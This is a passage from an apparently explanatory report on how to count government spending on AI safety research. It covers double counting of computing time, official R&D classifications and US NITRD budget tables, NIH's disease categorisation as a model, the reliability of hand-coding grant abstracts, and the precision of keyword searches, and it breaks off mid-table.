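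Double counting can also happen without a public supercomputer. If a team spends $100,000 of its grant on cloud time, the grant total already includes that money. An analyst who finds the hours in the team's published paper and adds their market value would count them twice. This could easily happen with the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 in cash per project. The institute's *Grants* says that some projects may also receive extra funding or computing time, so the analyst needs to know whether a project paid for its hours from the grant or received them as extra support.

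### Access that companies provide

Researchers who study the most advanced models often need access that ordinary customers don't have, for example to test a model before its release or with its safeguards switched off. The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits. Such access can be more useful to a safety project than another £100,000, but it is not public spending when a company provides it for free.

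A government may still spend money to arrange the access. Lawyers have to negotiate the terms, and engineers may have to build a secure system for handling an unreleased model. If a company gives researchers $200,000 in API credits, which pay for using its models over the internet, and the government spends $60,000 on the agreement and the secure system, public spending is $60,000. If the people who did this work belong to an institute whose budget is already in the tally, the analyst should not add their salaries again.

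The $200,000 belongs in a separate column for private support. It is probably more than the company gave up, because the list price includes profit and the credits may use computers that would otherwise have been idle. Special access to an unreleased model is even harder to price, since companies don't normally sell it.

Analysts who want to know whether safety researchers have enough resources, whoever provides them, need a total of all resources, separate from the public spending figure. Some would instead add private support to the public figure, but that figure could then rise because a company increased its prices, even if the government had done nothing. It would also hide how much researchers depend on the companies whose models they study, and those companies can often withdraw their help.

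The AWS credits in the Alignment Project should be treated the same way. AWS supplies them free, so they are private support even though a government institute helps hand them out. The £5 million is also an upper limit, and researchers may use less.

### Datasets and test environments

Two teams can share a dataset at almost no cost, but they cannot use the same processor-hour, so the usual prices for computing time don't work well for data.

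Suppose a government spends $2 million on a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and 40 research teams use it, three of them for safety research. If each of the three safety projects lists the dataset at its full cost, the safety total rises by $6 million. Dividing the cost equally among all 40 teams gives $150,000 for safety. That share would fall if another 40 teams downloaded the data for other purposes, even though the safety researchers would still have the same data.

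It is simpler to classify the dataset by the reason for making it. If the government paid for the conversations so that researchers could study how people trick chatbots into giving dangerous advice, the $2 million counts once as safety research, and the projects that use the data add nothing to the total. If the dataset was made for a different purpose, it isn't counted, even if safety researchers find it useful. For example, the UK has invested £8 million in OpenBind, a dataset for drug discovery that shows how molecules attach to proteins. Someone might use it to study whether AI could help design a toxin, but the £8 million still wouldn't count as safety spending.

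Test environments are partly like data and partly like computing time. Many teams can copy the software, so an analyst should count its development cost only once. Each test run also uses processor-hours, which belong with the other computing time.

### Hours beside dollars

The main argument for reporting physical units is that they do not change when prices do. If the market price of a processor-hour falls from $3 to $2, the value of the team's 500,000 hours falls from $1.5 million to $1 million. A reader who saw only the dollar figures would think the government had cut its support by a third. A reader with the number of hours can apply a different price, or leave the hours out if another budget already covers them.

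Hours are less useful to legislators, who vote on money and cannot easily compare 500,000 processor-hours with ten doctoral students. A new chip can also do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so hours are hard to compare unless the record names the chip. The UK government instead describes AIRR's total capacity by speed, and plans to increase it from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). Analysts could similarly convert hours on different chips into calculations, although experiments rarely reach a chip's top speed.

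These problems are good reasons to publish a price as well, but they don't justify publishing only the price. The record for the invented team could look like this, if it also used the API credits and the general-purpose version of the dataset:

| Support | Quantity | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | One award | $400,000 |
| Supercomputer | 500,000 processor-hours, with the chip's name | $0.8 million at full cost, outside the cash total |
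| Model access | $200,000 of company credits at list price | $60,000 to arrange it, unless already in an institute's budget |
| Public dataset | One of 40 teams using it | Nothing added |

The record should also give the hours the team used, since these can differ from the hours awarded. UKRI sets usage quotas on AIRR projects and can pause them when more urgent national work needs the machines. If the team used only 350,000 of its hours, the full cost of its computing time would be $560,000.

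## Why do official research statistics not show AI safety?

Governments sort their published research budgets by purpose, scientific field or technology, and none of the main classifications has a heading for AI safety. They count AI safety spending with other work under headings such as computer science and cyber security. The United States comes closest to showing it, because its agencies report AI research separately, but they give no figure for safety research.

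### Purpose, field and industry

For international comparisons, governments report their R&D budgets by socio-economic objective, meaning the public purpose of the money. The usual classification, known by its French initials as NABS, has 14 objectives, including health, energy, defence, and transport and telecommunications. Two of the 14 cover the general advancement of knowledge, one for research paid for from universities' general funding and the other for research paid for from other sources.

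Statisticians classify research funding by its primary objective. An alignment grant from a research council would normally fall under general advancement of knowledge, which also covers astronomy and medieval history. NSF's safety project on power systems could go under energy, its project on self-driving software under transport, and DARPA's program against deception under defence. If statisticians classified NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program as a whole rather than project by project, all its projects would probably go under general knowledge.

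The OECD's Frascati Manual also classifies research by field. Most technical AI safety work belongs to computer and information sciences, along with all other AI software research. Research on computer chips that report what they are running would go under electrical and information engineering, and a study of how AI affects elections would go under social science.

Australia and New Zealand use a much more detailed list of fields. The 2020 edition of their joint research classification has one group for artificial intelligence and another for machine learning, each divided into six-digit codes. The placements below are judgements about typical projects.

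| Project | Likely field code |
|---|---|
| Resisting tampered inputs | 461101, adversarial machine learning |
| Reducing bias in decisions | 460805, fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems |
| Proving that software meets a specification | 461203, formal methods for software |
| Removing personal data from a model | 460402, data and information privacy |
| Finding harmful concepts inside a network | 461104, neural networks |
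| Training a model on human ratings | 461105, reinforcement learning |

The codes suit the broad definition better than the narrow one. Research on tampered inputs and fairness is fairly easy to find because each topic has its own code, but alignment and interpretability, which are more central to the narrow definition, share codes with ordinary capability research. Counting only the codes with safety-related names would therefore leave out most of the work on severe risks.

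Government contracts often carry an industry code, which describes the type of business rather than the aim of the work. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 US contracts whose descriptions mention AI. Two industry groups, professional services and information, account for 98 percent of the spending. A contract to attack a model in search of weaknesses could easily have the same code as one to build an office chatbot.

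### Twelve categories of US computing research

US agencies report their computing research through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which sorts it into program component areas. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President’s FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) lists 12 areas. Four are the most likely to contain AI safety research. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

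| Area | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| Cyber security and privacy | 745.9 | 833.8 | 502.9 |
| Robotics and autonomous systems | 500.2 | 427.9 | 278.7 |
| Networked physical systems | 215.9 | 252.2 | 91.5 |
| The other eight areas | 7,519.1 | 7,759.8 | 5,125.0 |
| Total | 11,218.1 | 11,631.1 | 7,832.1 |

Funding in the AI area drops 22 percent between 2025 and 2026, but the 2025 figure is an estimate based on enacted appropriations, while the 2026 figure is the president's request. The council published the request in May 2026, a year after the president sent his budget to Congress and four months after Congress rejected the deep cuts to science. The council warns that the 2026 figures may differ from final spending.

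Budget requests can also be too high. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President’s FY2025 Budget* (2024) reports that NIST requested $84.8 million in the AI area for fiscal year 2025, about twice its 2024 level. The later supplement lists NIST's 2025 figure as $47.1 million. An analyst who treated the request as evidence of growing safety work at NIST would have counted an increase that mostly did not happen.

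Some relevant research is missing from all 12 areas. The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, participates in the program but has no line in the budget tables. Its TrojAI project develops ways to detect hidden behaviour planted in a model, work that would count as safety research under most definitions.

### A focus area without a figure

The council lists six focus areas within AI: next-generation AI, collaboration between people and AI, the security and resilience of AI systems, datasets and test environments, standards and evaluation, and partnerships. Agencies report one sum for the whole AI area, with no dollar amount for any of the six. The safety research in NSF's $550 million for 2024, for example, could be a few million or a large share.

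Even a figure for "security and resilience of AI systems" would be a poor measure of safety research. This focus area includes making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer, which is close to the narrow definition, but also countering cyberattacks that use AI, which is mostly ordinary security work. The council puts robustness under next-generation AI, evaluation under standards, and some work on reducing AI risks under collaboration.

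For the fiscal 2026 budget, NITRD gave agencies a definition of the AI area that includes "ensuring safety and security", along with research on ethical, legal and social implications. But agencies use the definition only to decide which spending belongs in the AI area, and they don't have to report how much goes to each kind of research.

Amounts for safety work do occasionally appear in the explanations of budget changes. In the 2024 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council explained changes of more than $10 million, and two of them are relevant:

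- The Department of Homeland Security wanted $16 million more for AI security and assurance, software assurance, data security and privacy. This was in the cyber security area, and the council did not divide it further.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, wanted $30 million more for computing infrastructure. Its staff would use the infrastructure to attack and defend leading AI systems in tests related to dangers such as insider threats and damage to critical infrastructure.

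These amounts are requested increases, so they don't show what the agencies already spent or later received. Homeland Security's whole cyber security area was supposed to grow from $24.4 million to $49.5 million, but the later estimate for 2025 was $35.7 million. Nobody outside the department can tell how much of the requested $16 million it received. Anyone counting the nuclear agency's $30 million would also first have to separate research from testing.

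### Where agencies put a borderline project

NITRD tells agencies to report each activity under the area most specific to it. In its examples, research on exploiting flaws in an AI system's goals goes under AI, while research that uses AI to improve cyber security goes under cyber security. Research on robots goes under robotics even if the robots use machine vision, but research on autonomous agents that exist only in software goes under AI.

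Under these rules, a study of whether a software agent hides its intentions belongs in the AI area, but a study of whether a warehouse robot stops when told to belongs in robotics, even if both use the same training method and mathematics. An analyst who looked only at the AI area would find most research on chatbots and software agents but miss much of the work on machines that move.

The descriptions of the other areas also include relevant work. The cyber security area emphasizes resilient and secure AI. The networked physical systems area covers machines that combine computing with sensors and moving parts, such as power grids and medical devices, and it includes assured autonomy. The robotics area includes physical safety standards and real-world tests.

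Agencies don't always report a program under the area an outsider would expect. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program sounds like it belongs under networked physical systems, but DARPA reports nothing in that area. The National Science and Technology Council attributed most or all of a $32.8 million fall in DARPA's AI request to the completion of five programs, including Assured Autonomy and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The other three covered software certification, common sense in machines, and AI that understands human teams, so the $32.8 million can't be used as a safety figure either.

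### How the cross-cutting table works

The government publishes a second table because some AI research is reported outside the AI area. Each agency first reports all its computing research once, under the most specific areas. Then it estimates what fraction of its spending in the other 11 areas also advances AI. The Department of Energy, for example, requested $38 million for cyber security research in 2026 and counted $19 million of it as AI-related. The full $38 million stays under cyber security, and the $19 million appears again in the second table.

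Total AI research = AI area + AI-related fractions of the other areas

For 2026, this gives $1,834.0 million plus $988.8 million, or just over $2.8 billion of the $7.8 billion requested for all computing research. Adding the AI total to the cyber security total would count $65.6 million twice, because both totals include it.

The agencies apportion this spending themselves, and they can see the budgets, which outsiders usually can't. But their estimates differ widely. Homeland Security counted 84 percent of its 2026 cyber security request as AI-related, while the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, counted 1.5 percent. The two departments may do very different research, or they may define "AI-related" differently.

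NIH, the government's main funder of medical research, accounts for more than half of the $988.8 million. It counts 40.3 percent of its large-scale data research as AI-related in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the fractions for its other large areas are equally steady. NIH probably estimated the fractions once and applied them to all three years, since it could not yet know which awards it would make in 2026. In the 2024 supplement, the fraction for large-scale data research was 30.5 percent. For fiscal year 2024, the higher fraction adds about $130 million to the AI research total, or 13 times the annual budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

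The table can also miss AI research altogether. In the 2024 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council attributed a $21 million fall in DARPA's data management research to the end of GARD and three of the other programs, at least two of which have AI in their names. Yet the cross-cutting table in the same document lists no AI-related work by DARPA in data management.

The federal AI total for fiscal year 2024 was about $3 billion in the 2024 supplement and $3.9 billion in the 2026 supplement. Some of the increase is real, because the first figure used enacted appropriations and the second used final budget authority, which included more supplemental money. However, the Department of Veterans Affairs figure for the same year rose from $10 million to $47 million, which looks more like a change in what the department counted. A safety program of $10 million a year is far too small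 to notice in a total that was revised by $0.9 billion.

A safety version of the table would need a fraction for every area, including AI itself. Suppose an agency spends $40 million on AI, $30 million on cyber security and $10 million on robotics, and its staff judge that 10, 20 and 50 percent of these amounts, respectively, go to AI safety. The safety total is $4 million plus $6 million plus $5 million, or $15 million, and nearly three quarters of it comes from outside the AI area.

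Official statistics have no table for AI safety research, mainly because nobody with authority over the agencies has required one. NITRD started its AI accounting in response to a 2019 executive order that called for a standard way to report AI research, and a 2020 law also requires consistent reporting. Both concern AI as a whole. The government does publish totals for narrower subjects when it wants them. Advanced wireless research, a subdivision of the communications area, has its own table, which lists a request of $173.6 million for 2026. The AI area has no such subdivision.

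### Strategy 4

The government's plans come close to having an official safety category. The 2023 national strategy for AI research has nine parts, and Strategy 4 is to "ensure the safety and security of AI systems". If agencies had reported their funding by strategy, analysts would have had an official figure, though a debatable one.

The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) sorts federal work by these nine strategies, but its summary table gives no spending figures. The table marks an X for each strategy to which an agency devotes some level of effort, so an agency with one small project gets the same X as one with a large program. Eleven of the 21 agencies and offices have an X under Strategy 4. The report's only spending chart divides spending into the AI area and the AI-related fractions of other areas, rather than by strategy.

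NITRD says its accounting is aligned with the strategies in the 2019 version of the plan, but its published table divides the money by agency, year and program component area, not by strategy. The May 2026 supplement doesn't provide a breakdown by strategy either. It appears to be the latest in the series, with no fiscal 2027 edition found as of early October 2026.

Giving each strategy a budget would be hard because some programs fit more than one category. The progress report's NSF examples for Strategy 4 are Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and a much larger cybersecurity program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. The council acknowledges that the cybersecurity program is not specific to AI, although it supports work on detecting faked videos and making models less prone to inventing facts. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities*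 (2024) also lists the program under the security of wireless and other networks. Counting all its money under Strategy 4 would greatly overstate safety research, but excluding the program would leave out real safety projects.

### What NIH does for diseases

NIH has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Patients' groups and members of Congress want to know how much it spends on diabetes or Alzheimer's disease, but NIH consists of many institutes, and a single project can concern several diseases. The institutes used to apply their own definitions and methods. A 2006 law required NIH to code its research uniformly, and since fiscal year 2008 it has published spending through a system called Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization, which covers hundreds of categories.

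NIH experts define each category by choosing terms and concepts that identify it. Software then searches the descriptions of funded projects for these terms and assigns each project to every category it matches. NIH publishes the list of projects behind each total, so readers can check which projects the diabetes figure includes, for example. A project on diabetes and heart disease generally counts in full under both categories, so adding the category totals would count some funding more than once.

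NIH describes the totals as estimates and says that it does not budget by category. For example, institutes don't receive a set amount that they have to spend on diabetes. The categories describe projects that NIH has already chosen, mostly on scientific merit.

An AI safety category could work the same way. A central office would write one definition and apply it to every agency's abstracts, so program managers would not have to estimate fractions. The office could also apply a revised definition to old abstracts to produce a consistent series for past years.

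Diseases are easier to categorise than AI safety. A description of a diabetes project will usually name the disease, even if doctors disagree about its boundaries. A project on alignment may never use the word, and a project that does use it may be product development. NIH also holds descriptions of all its projects in one system, while DARPA does much of its research through contracts with less public detail, and some of it is secret. Counting whole projects would also give only an upper limit on safety funding. Disease totals have the same weakness, but they are mostly used to follow one subject over time, where it matters less than in a debate about whether safety gets 1 percent of AI funding or 10 percent.

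### Should there be an official category?

An official AI safety category would make statistics comparable across agencies and years by applying the same rule to all of them, whereas each analyst now chooses their own. Other countries could also adopt the category, as they adopted NABS.

Reporting AI safety spending separately would also make governments more accountable. A government that names safety and security as one of its research goals should be able to say what it spends on them, and legislators can't judge from an X whether an agency has taken the goal seriously. Agencies can estimate this spending better than outsiders can, because they hold the full proposals and internal budgets. They already estimate AI-related fractions and report wireless research separately, so the method would not be new.

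One objection to an AI safety category is that its definition would soon be out of date. The OECD makes this argument about surveys of AI research in general. By the time officials have developed, checked and sent out a survey, new subfields may have appeared and the definitions may no longer fit. AI safety changes at least as fast. A category written in 2018 might have focused on tampered images and self-driving cars, and would have barely covered agents that work unsupervised for hours. Updating the definition solves that problem but makes new figures impossible to compare with older ones, unless somebody also reclassifies the old awards.

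The reporting burden is a more practical objection. More than 20 agencies and departments would have to examine their work in up to 12 areas, often to find small amounts. Mistakes already happen with simpler categories. In the 2024 supplement, the council attributed part of a $37.8 million increase in military communications research to an oversight in data collection. Busy officials asked for a safety fraction might well choose 5 percent and repeat it every year. That figure would look more authoritative than an outsider's estimate but be no more accurate.

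An official AI safety category would also give agencies a reason to change how they describe their projects. If Congress rewarded safety spending, program managers would relabel reliability or security projects as safety. If an administration disliked the term, they would stop using it, and the official figure would fall while the research continued. Using software to search abstracts doesn't prevent this, because researchers write the abstracts and can change their wording too.

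These objections apply to unofficial tallies as well. Outside analysts also need a definition, which will become outdated, and they work from the same abstracts with less additional information. But an official figure can affect budgets directly, which makes errors more harmful and relabelling more tempting. NIH's practice of keeping its categories separate from its budgeting is therefore worth copying.

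On balance, a modest official category would be better than none. The simplest version would be a subdivision of the AI area, like the one for wireless research, with a second table for safety work in cyber security, robotics and networked physical systems. Separate columns for severe risks and for other harms would let readers apply either the narrow or the broad definition. Above all, agencies should publish a list of the awards they counted and the fraction of each that they included, at least for work that is not secret. Outsiders who disagreed with the official definition could then recalculate the total without finding the awards again.

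## How reliable is it to read and sort grants by hand?

Reading award abstracts and sorting them by hand can give a rough estimate of what share of a funder's grants is safety research over several years, but it is poor at detecting changes from one year to the next. Its main advantage is that a reader can usually tell a project about safety from one that only mentions it. However, few analysts have time to read every award, and two readers often disagree about the same abstract.

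The main example for AI is *Trust Issues*, in which the Federation of American Scientists sorted NSF awards from fiscal years 2018 to 2022.

### Five hundred abstracts

The federation's analysts started with NSF's online award search. They limited it to the computer science directorate, which funds most of NSF's AI research, and entered nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and abbreviations such as AI and ML. They kept the search wide to avoid missing relevant awards, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. It returned about 1,000 awards a year, many of which had little to do with AI.

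The analysts gave each award a random number and kept the 100 lowest for each year, which left 500 of about 5,000. They read each award's title and abstract and assigned it a primary aim, adding a secondary and a tertiary aim where the project seemed to have several. Four categories counted as trustworthy AI: interpretability, robustness or safety, fairness, and privacy. Two more covered capability research and the use of existing AI methods in other fields, such as analysing rainfall data to test an idea in climate science. The analysts put awards that were not about AI into "other" and excluded them from the calculation.

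These categories partly determined the result. None is for alignment or misuse prevention, so the analysts had to put awards on either topic under robustness or in a category outside trustworthy AI. Their example of interpretability research is finding out which features of a résumé raise its score in a ranking program. The study therefore covers most of the research in the broad definition, but its percentages can't be converted into a figure for the narrow one. Getting that figure would require going back to the individual awards.

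| Aim | Share of the directorate's AI funding |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI as the primary aim | 10 to 15% a year |
| Trustworthy AI as any aim | About 18% over the five years |
| Robustness or safety | About 6% |
| Interpretability | About 2% |
| Fairness | About 2% |
| Privacy, according to the summary | From 0.1% to about 5% |
| Privacy, according to the body | From under 1% to over 6% |

The study's summary and body give conflicting final figures for privacy's share. Their starting figures are compatible, since 0.1 percent is under 1 percent. The summary's figures imply that the share grew fiftyfold, while the body supports only "more than sixfold".

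The rise in privacy work is also hard to reconcile with the other results. The Federation of American Scientists found no trend in the total or in the other three areas. But if those three stayed at about 6, 2 and 2 percent, the growth in privacy would have raised the total from about 10 percent in 2018 to 15 or 16 percent in 2022. Either the other areas shrank a little as privacy grew, or the yearly figures vary so much by chance that a rise of this size is hard to detect.

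### How much 100 awards can show

Chance variation is large in a sample of this size. For a random sample of n awards in which a share p has some property, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If all 100 awards sampled from a year concerned AI and 12 percent were for trustworthy AI, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so the true share could easily be from 6 to 18 percent. If the directorate's share held for all of NSF's AI research, which received nearly $800 million a year, 6 points would be about $48 million, more than twice what NSF spent on its dedicated programs for trustworthy AI.

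The real margin of error is wider because many of the 100 awards were not about AI. The study's text doesn't give the number, but if half of them were sorted into "other", each yearly share is calculated from 50 awards and the margin is about 9 points.

Differences in award size widen the margin of error further, because the study reports shares of money. A few large awards can dominate a sample and reduce the information it provides. A common approximation of the effective sample size is the number of awards divided by 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of the award sizes divided by their average. If the standard deviation equals the average, 50 awards provide only about as much information as 25 awards of equal size.

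| Sample, with a true share of 12% | Margin for one year | Margin for five years together |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 awards a year are about AI | 6 points | 3 points |
| 50 a year are about AI | 9 points | 4 points |
| 50 a year, with very unequal sizes | 13 points | 6 points |

The five-year average is therefore much more trustworthy than any single year. Comparisons between two years are even less reliable, because both figures are uncertain. With 100 AI awards in each year, a rise from 10 to 15 percent could easily be due to chance. The difference would have to reach about 9 points to stand out, or about 13 points with 50 awards in each year. The federation's conclusion that there were no dramatic shifts is reasonable, since a jump from 10 to 30 percent would probably have shown up, but a steady rise of one point a year could have gone unnoticed.

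The privacy result is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Suppose privacy was the main aim of one award in 100 in 2018 and six in 100 in 2022. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would appear about 12 percent of the time. With four areas to examine, the chance of such a gap in at least one is higher. Comparing all awards before 2020, when the increase took off, with all awards after it would be a better test and might well support the federation's claim.

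One very large award can also greatly change a yearly figure. According to TRAILS (2025), the institute started in May 2023 with a single award of $20 million. That was too late for the study, but a similar award could have been in the pool. If a sample contained 100 AI awards worth $500,000 each, 12 of them for trustworthy AI, replacing one of the other 88 with a $20 million award for trustworthy AI would raise that topic's share of funding from 12 to 37 percent. Since the analysts drew about one award in ten, their sample would usually miss such an award, and the estimate would then be too low.

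The remedy is to read every award above, say, $2 million and sample only the smaller ones. A larger sample also helps. The federation did not expect the proportions to change much if it read 20 or 30 percent of the awards instead of 10. That may be right, but reading 300 a year would have cut the margin of error from about 6 points to less than 4.

Reading every grant may even be practical. In 2025, the Astral Codex Ten post *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* described a check of a list of over 3,400 NSF grants that Senator Ted Cruz had criticised as promoting diversity programs or left-wing propaganda. The blogger read 100 randomly chosen abstracts in an hour. At that speed, one person could read all 5,000 awards from the federation's search in about 50 hours, which would eliminate sampling error. Sorting by several aims would take longer than the blogger's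 three-way choice, but probably weeks rather than years.

### What an abstract leaves out

Reading more abstracts won't reveal safety research that the abstracts leave out. NSF's public database shows a title and a short description, and the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that its analysts may have missed aims that researchers stated only in the full application. A team might spend a quarter of its budget checking whether a robot's controller fails safely, but not mention this in an abstract about faster learning.

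Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, found a similar gap when they compared the full text of US agencies' notices inviting grant applications with the agencies' summaries and spending records. The full notices mentioned AI in ways that the shorter records did not. The comparison covered funding calls and AI in general, so it doesn't measure how many safety aims are missing from NSF abstracts, but it does suggest that short descriptions lead to undercounting.

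Abstracts can also exaggerate an aim. About 40 percent of the grants Astral Codex Ten checked did not fit the senator's description, and most of these were ordinary science projects with a sentence about outreach to women or minorities. One concerned security flaws in devices that run without batteries. The blogger suspected that applicants added these sentences to please the funder. A careful reader would disregard a single sentence of that kind about safety, but a grant is harder to classify when a third of its abstract is about safety and none of its experiments are.

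Nobody knows whether the missing aims and the exaggerated ones cancel out. An analyst could get some idea by choosing 30 finished awards at random, reading the papers they produced, and counting how often the papers would have changed the classification.

### When two readers disagree

Even with complete descriptions, the result depends on who does the sorting. The usual check is for two people, called coders, to classify the same awards without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they read 100 awards and decide which ones are safety research:

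| | Coder B: safety | Coder B: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: safety | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Coder A: not safety | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 88 of the 100 awards, but 80 of those are awards that both marked as not safety, many of them easy cases. Someone who marked every award as not safety, without reading any, would still agree with coder A 86 percent of the time.

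Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each coder marked 14 awards at random, they would both say "safety" for about 2 percent of the awards (0.14 × 0.14) and both say "not safety" for about 74 percent (0.86 × 0.86). Chance agreement is therefore about 76 percent, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate".

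The two coders report the same total, 14 percent, although they agree on only eight of the 20 awards that either of them marked. The total may still be right, since errors on individual awards can cancel out. But the two lists may give quite different funding totals, especially if one of the disputed awards is large.

Errors that both coders make are more dangerous, and kappa can't detect them. If a vague rule leads both coders to mark 5 percent of the 88 non-safety awards in a sample as safety, the measured share of safety awards rises by more than 4 points. Their kappa could still be excellent, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

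Kappa also has a known weakness, which is that a few disagreements lower it sharply when one answer is much more common than the other, because chance agreement is then high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) contains an extreme case. Pairs of scientists judged whether each comment in part of a collection of peer reviews was correct. For reviews written by people, they agreed on 84.7 percent of the comments, but kappa was only 0.12.

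Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one answer dominates. It was 0.81 for those peer-review comments. For the two coders above, it would be 0.84, compared with a kappa of 0.50. Both are correct, but in a safety tally, agreement that hundreds of unrelated awards are unrelated raises AC1 a lot. Kappa is a more useful warning when the awards that matter are rare. It is best to publish the four numbers in the table so that readers can calculate either measure.

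Kappa is also imprecise when the check covers few awards. With 100 awards, the kappa of 0.50 in this example has a 95 percent range of roughly 0.24 to 0.77, so the coders' agreement could be anywhere from poor to quite good.

Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists sorted awards into specific research areas instead of just "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy", partly in the hope of greater agreement, but they don't report how often two people sorted the same award alike. They may have sorted well, but without that figure nobody can tell how much of the 10 to 15 percent depends on who did the reading. Another team could find out, because the federation linked to the sampled awards and their classifications. At the blogger's speed, a second reading of all 500 would take about five hours.

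Researchers in other fields have checked agreement between coders without much trouble. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used 16 volunteers to score reports about AI models. Pairs of volunteers independently scored a random part of the material, 390 judgements in total, and gave exactly the same score 85.4 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, allows for changing pairs of coders and gives partial credit for near misses. It was 0.75 for one set of reports and 0.83 for the other.

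### Hand counts since then

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar hand count of AI safety awards made in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is based on different documents or addresses different questions.

Bateyko and Levy searched 40,514 US funding notices from 2009 to 2024 for AI terms and read the 633 that matched. They discarded more than a third as irrelevant and sorted the remaining 407 by their relation to AI. In 124, AI was a subject of research, and in 109 the agency only suggested it as a tool. They did not calculate what share concerned safety. Their collection has no NSF notices, probably because NSF publishes them elsewhere, and they left out the defence and intelligence agencies. Their description of the method includes no figure for agreement between readers.

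Reading grants by hand turned up a 2024 State Department grant to reduce the risks of using AI to design dangerous chemicals. It would probably count as AI safety research even under a narrow definition, and an analyst who looked only at science agencies would miss it.

The European Research Council's *ERC report shows frontier AI research can help deliver EU rules* (2026) announced a review of 238 projects that use AI in health, with a total budget of €450 million. In the announcement, the council connects the projects to EU rules on trustworthy AI but doesn't say how much of the money pays for safety research. Counting the whole €450 million would treat almost any medical use of AI as safety research.

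The Astral Codex Ten check is the closest in method because it used a random sample of NSF abstracts, but it concerned a political argument about diversity programs. The blogger marked 20 of the 100 grants as borderline and wrote that any fair reader would get similar numbers. No second reader tested that claim. Still, a separate borderline category is good practice because it lets readers see that 40 percent of the sample fitted the description without the borderline grants and 60 percent with them.

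### What a checkable count would publish

Someone else can check a hand count if they can repeat it and see where the answers differ. To do this, they need the coding rules, the list of awards, each coder's separate decisions, the disputed cases and a range for the total.

The rules have to cover recurring borderline cases, which a one-line definition won't settle. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is a useful model, although the study sorted conference papers instead of grants and used language models for most of the reading. Under its rules, work on resisting tampered inputs counts as safety for language models and agents, but as reliability for narrow image-recognition models. Interpretability counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even very small ones, but explanations for the people affected by a decision count as ethics. People sorting grants can apply these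 rules consistently even if they disagree with them.

The rules for what counts as safety can affect the results more than the coders' skill does. Silva compared the study's results with another team's classification of many of the same papers. Of the 1,882 papers that the other team had called safety, only 27 percent were in the study's safety class, mainly because the other team also counted robustness and verification.

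The award list should give award numbers and amounts, and include the awards that the coders rejected so that readers can check for mistaken exclusions. It should also keep each coder's original decisions after the coders have discussed them. If it contains only the agreed answers, readers can't calculate kappa or see which kinds of award the coders disagreed about.

Disputed cases show where the rules need work. In Silva's study, one author labelled the papers on which two models had disagreed. The main model made 18 errors at the first screening stage, all of them papers it should have left out. Some of these used "bias" in its statistical sense, not its social one. An analyst who found that pattern among grants could add a sentence to the rules and reread the affected awards. Reviewing only disputed cases misses those that both coders got wrong, so the review should include some awards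 on which they agreed.

The count should be reported as a range that reflects disagreement between coders. The federation's 10 to 15 percent describes how the estimate moved from year to year, not how much coders disagreed. In the example with two coders, eight of the 100 awards were counted as safety research by both and 20 by at least one, so the safety share of the sample is between 8 and 20 percent. If a third reader examined the 12 disputed awards and accepted five, the best estimate would be 13 percent. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range to about 3 to 28 percent. With 500 awards and the same rate of disagreement, it would still be about 6 to 24 percent, so once a sample is that large, clearer rules would narrow the range more than reading more awards.

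## How well do keyword searches and machine classifiers find AI safety awards?

Software can classify every award in a database, which avoids the sampling error of a hand count. But few awards fund AI safety research, so even software that classifies 97 of every 100 awards correctly can be wrong about most of the awards it tags as AI safety. Before analysts use a method's total, they need to know how often it tags unrelated awards and how often it misses relevant ones.

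Precision is the share of tagged awards that really meet the definition of AI safety research. Recall is the share of all awards meeting the definition that the method finds. If a database contains 100 safety awards and a search tags 80 awards, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 60 percent. Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, which is high only if both are high:

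F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For this search, F1 is 67 percent.

### Searching for words

To run a keyword search, an analyst lists terms, chooses which parts of each record to search (usually the title and abstract), and decides how many of the terms an award must contain. The analyst then reads some of the results, removes terms that bring in too much unrelated work, adds terms from relevant awards that the search missed, and runs the search again.

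The obvious words for AI safety also have other meanings:

| Term | What the analyst wants | What else the search returns |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing harm from AI systems | Patient safety, road safety, food safety |
| Alignment | Making AI systems pursue the intended goals | Matching gene sequences, lining up lenses |
| Robust | Systems that work under attack or in unfamiliar conditions | "A robust training plan" and other ordinary praise |
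| Control | Keeping AI systems within limits that people set | Control groups, disease control |

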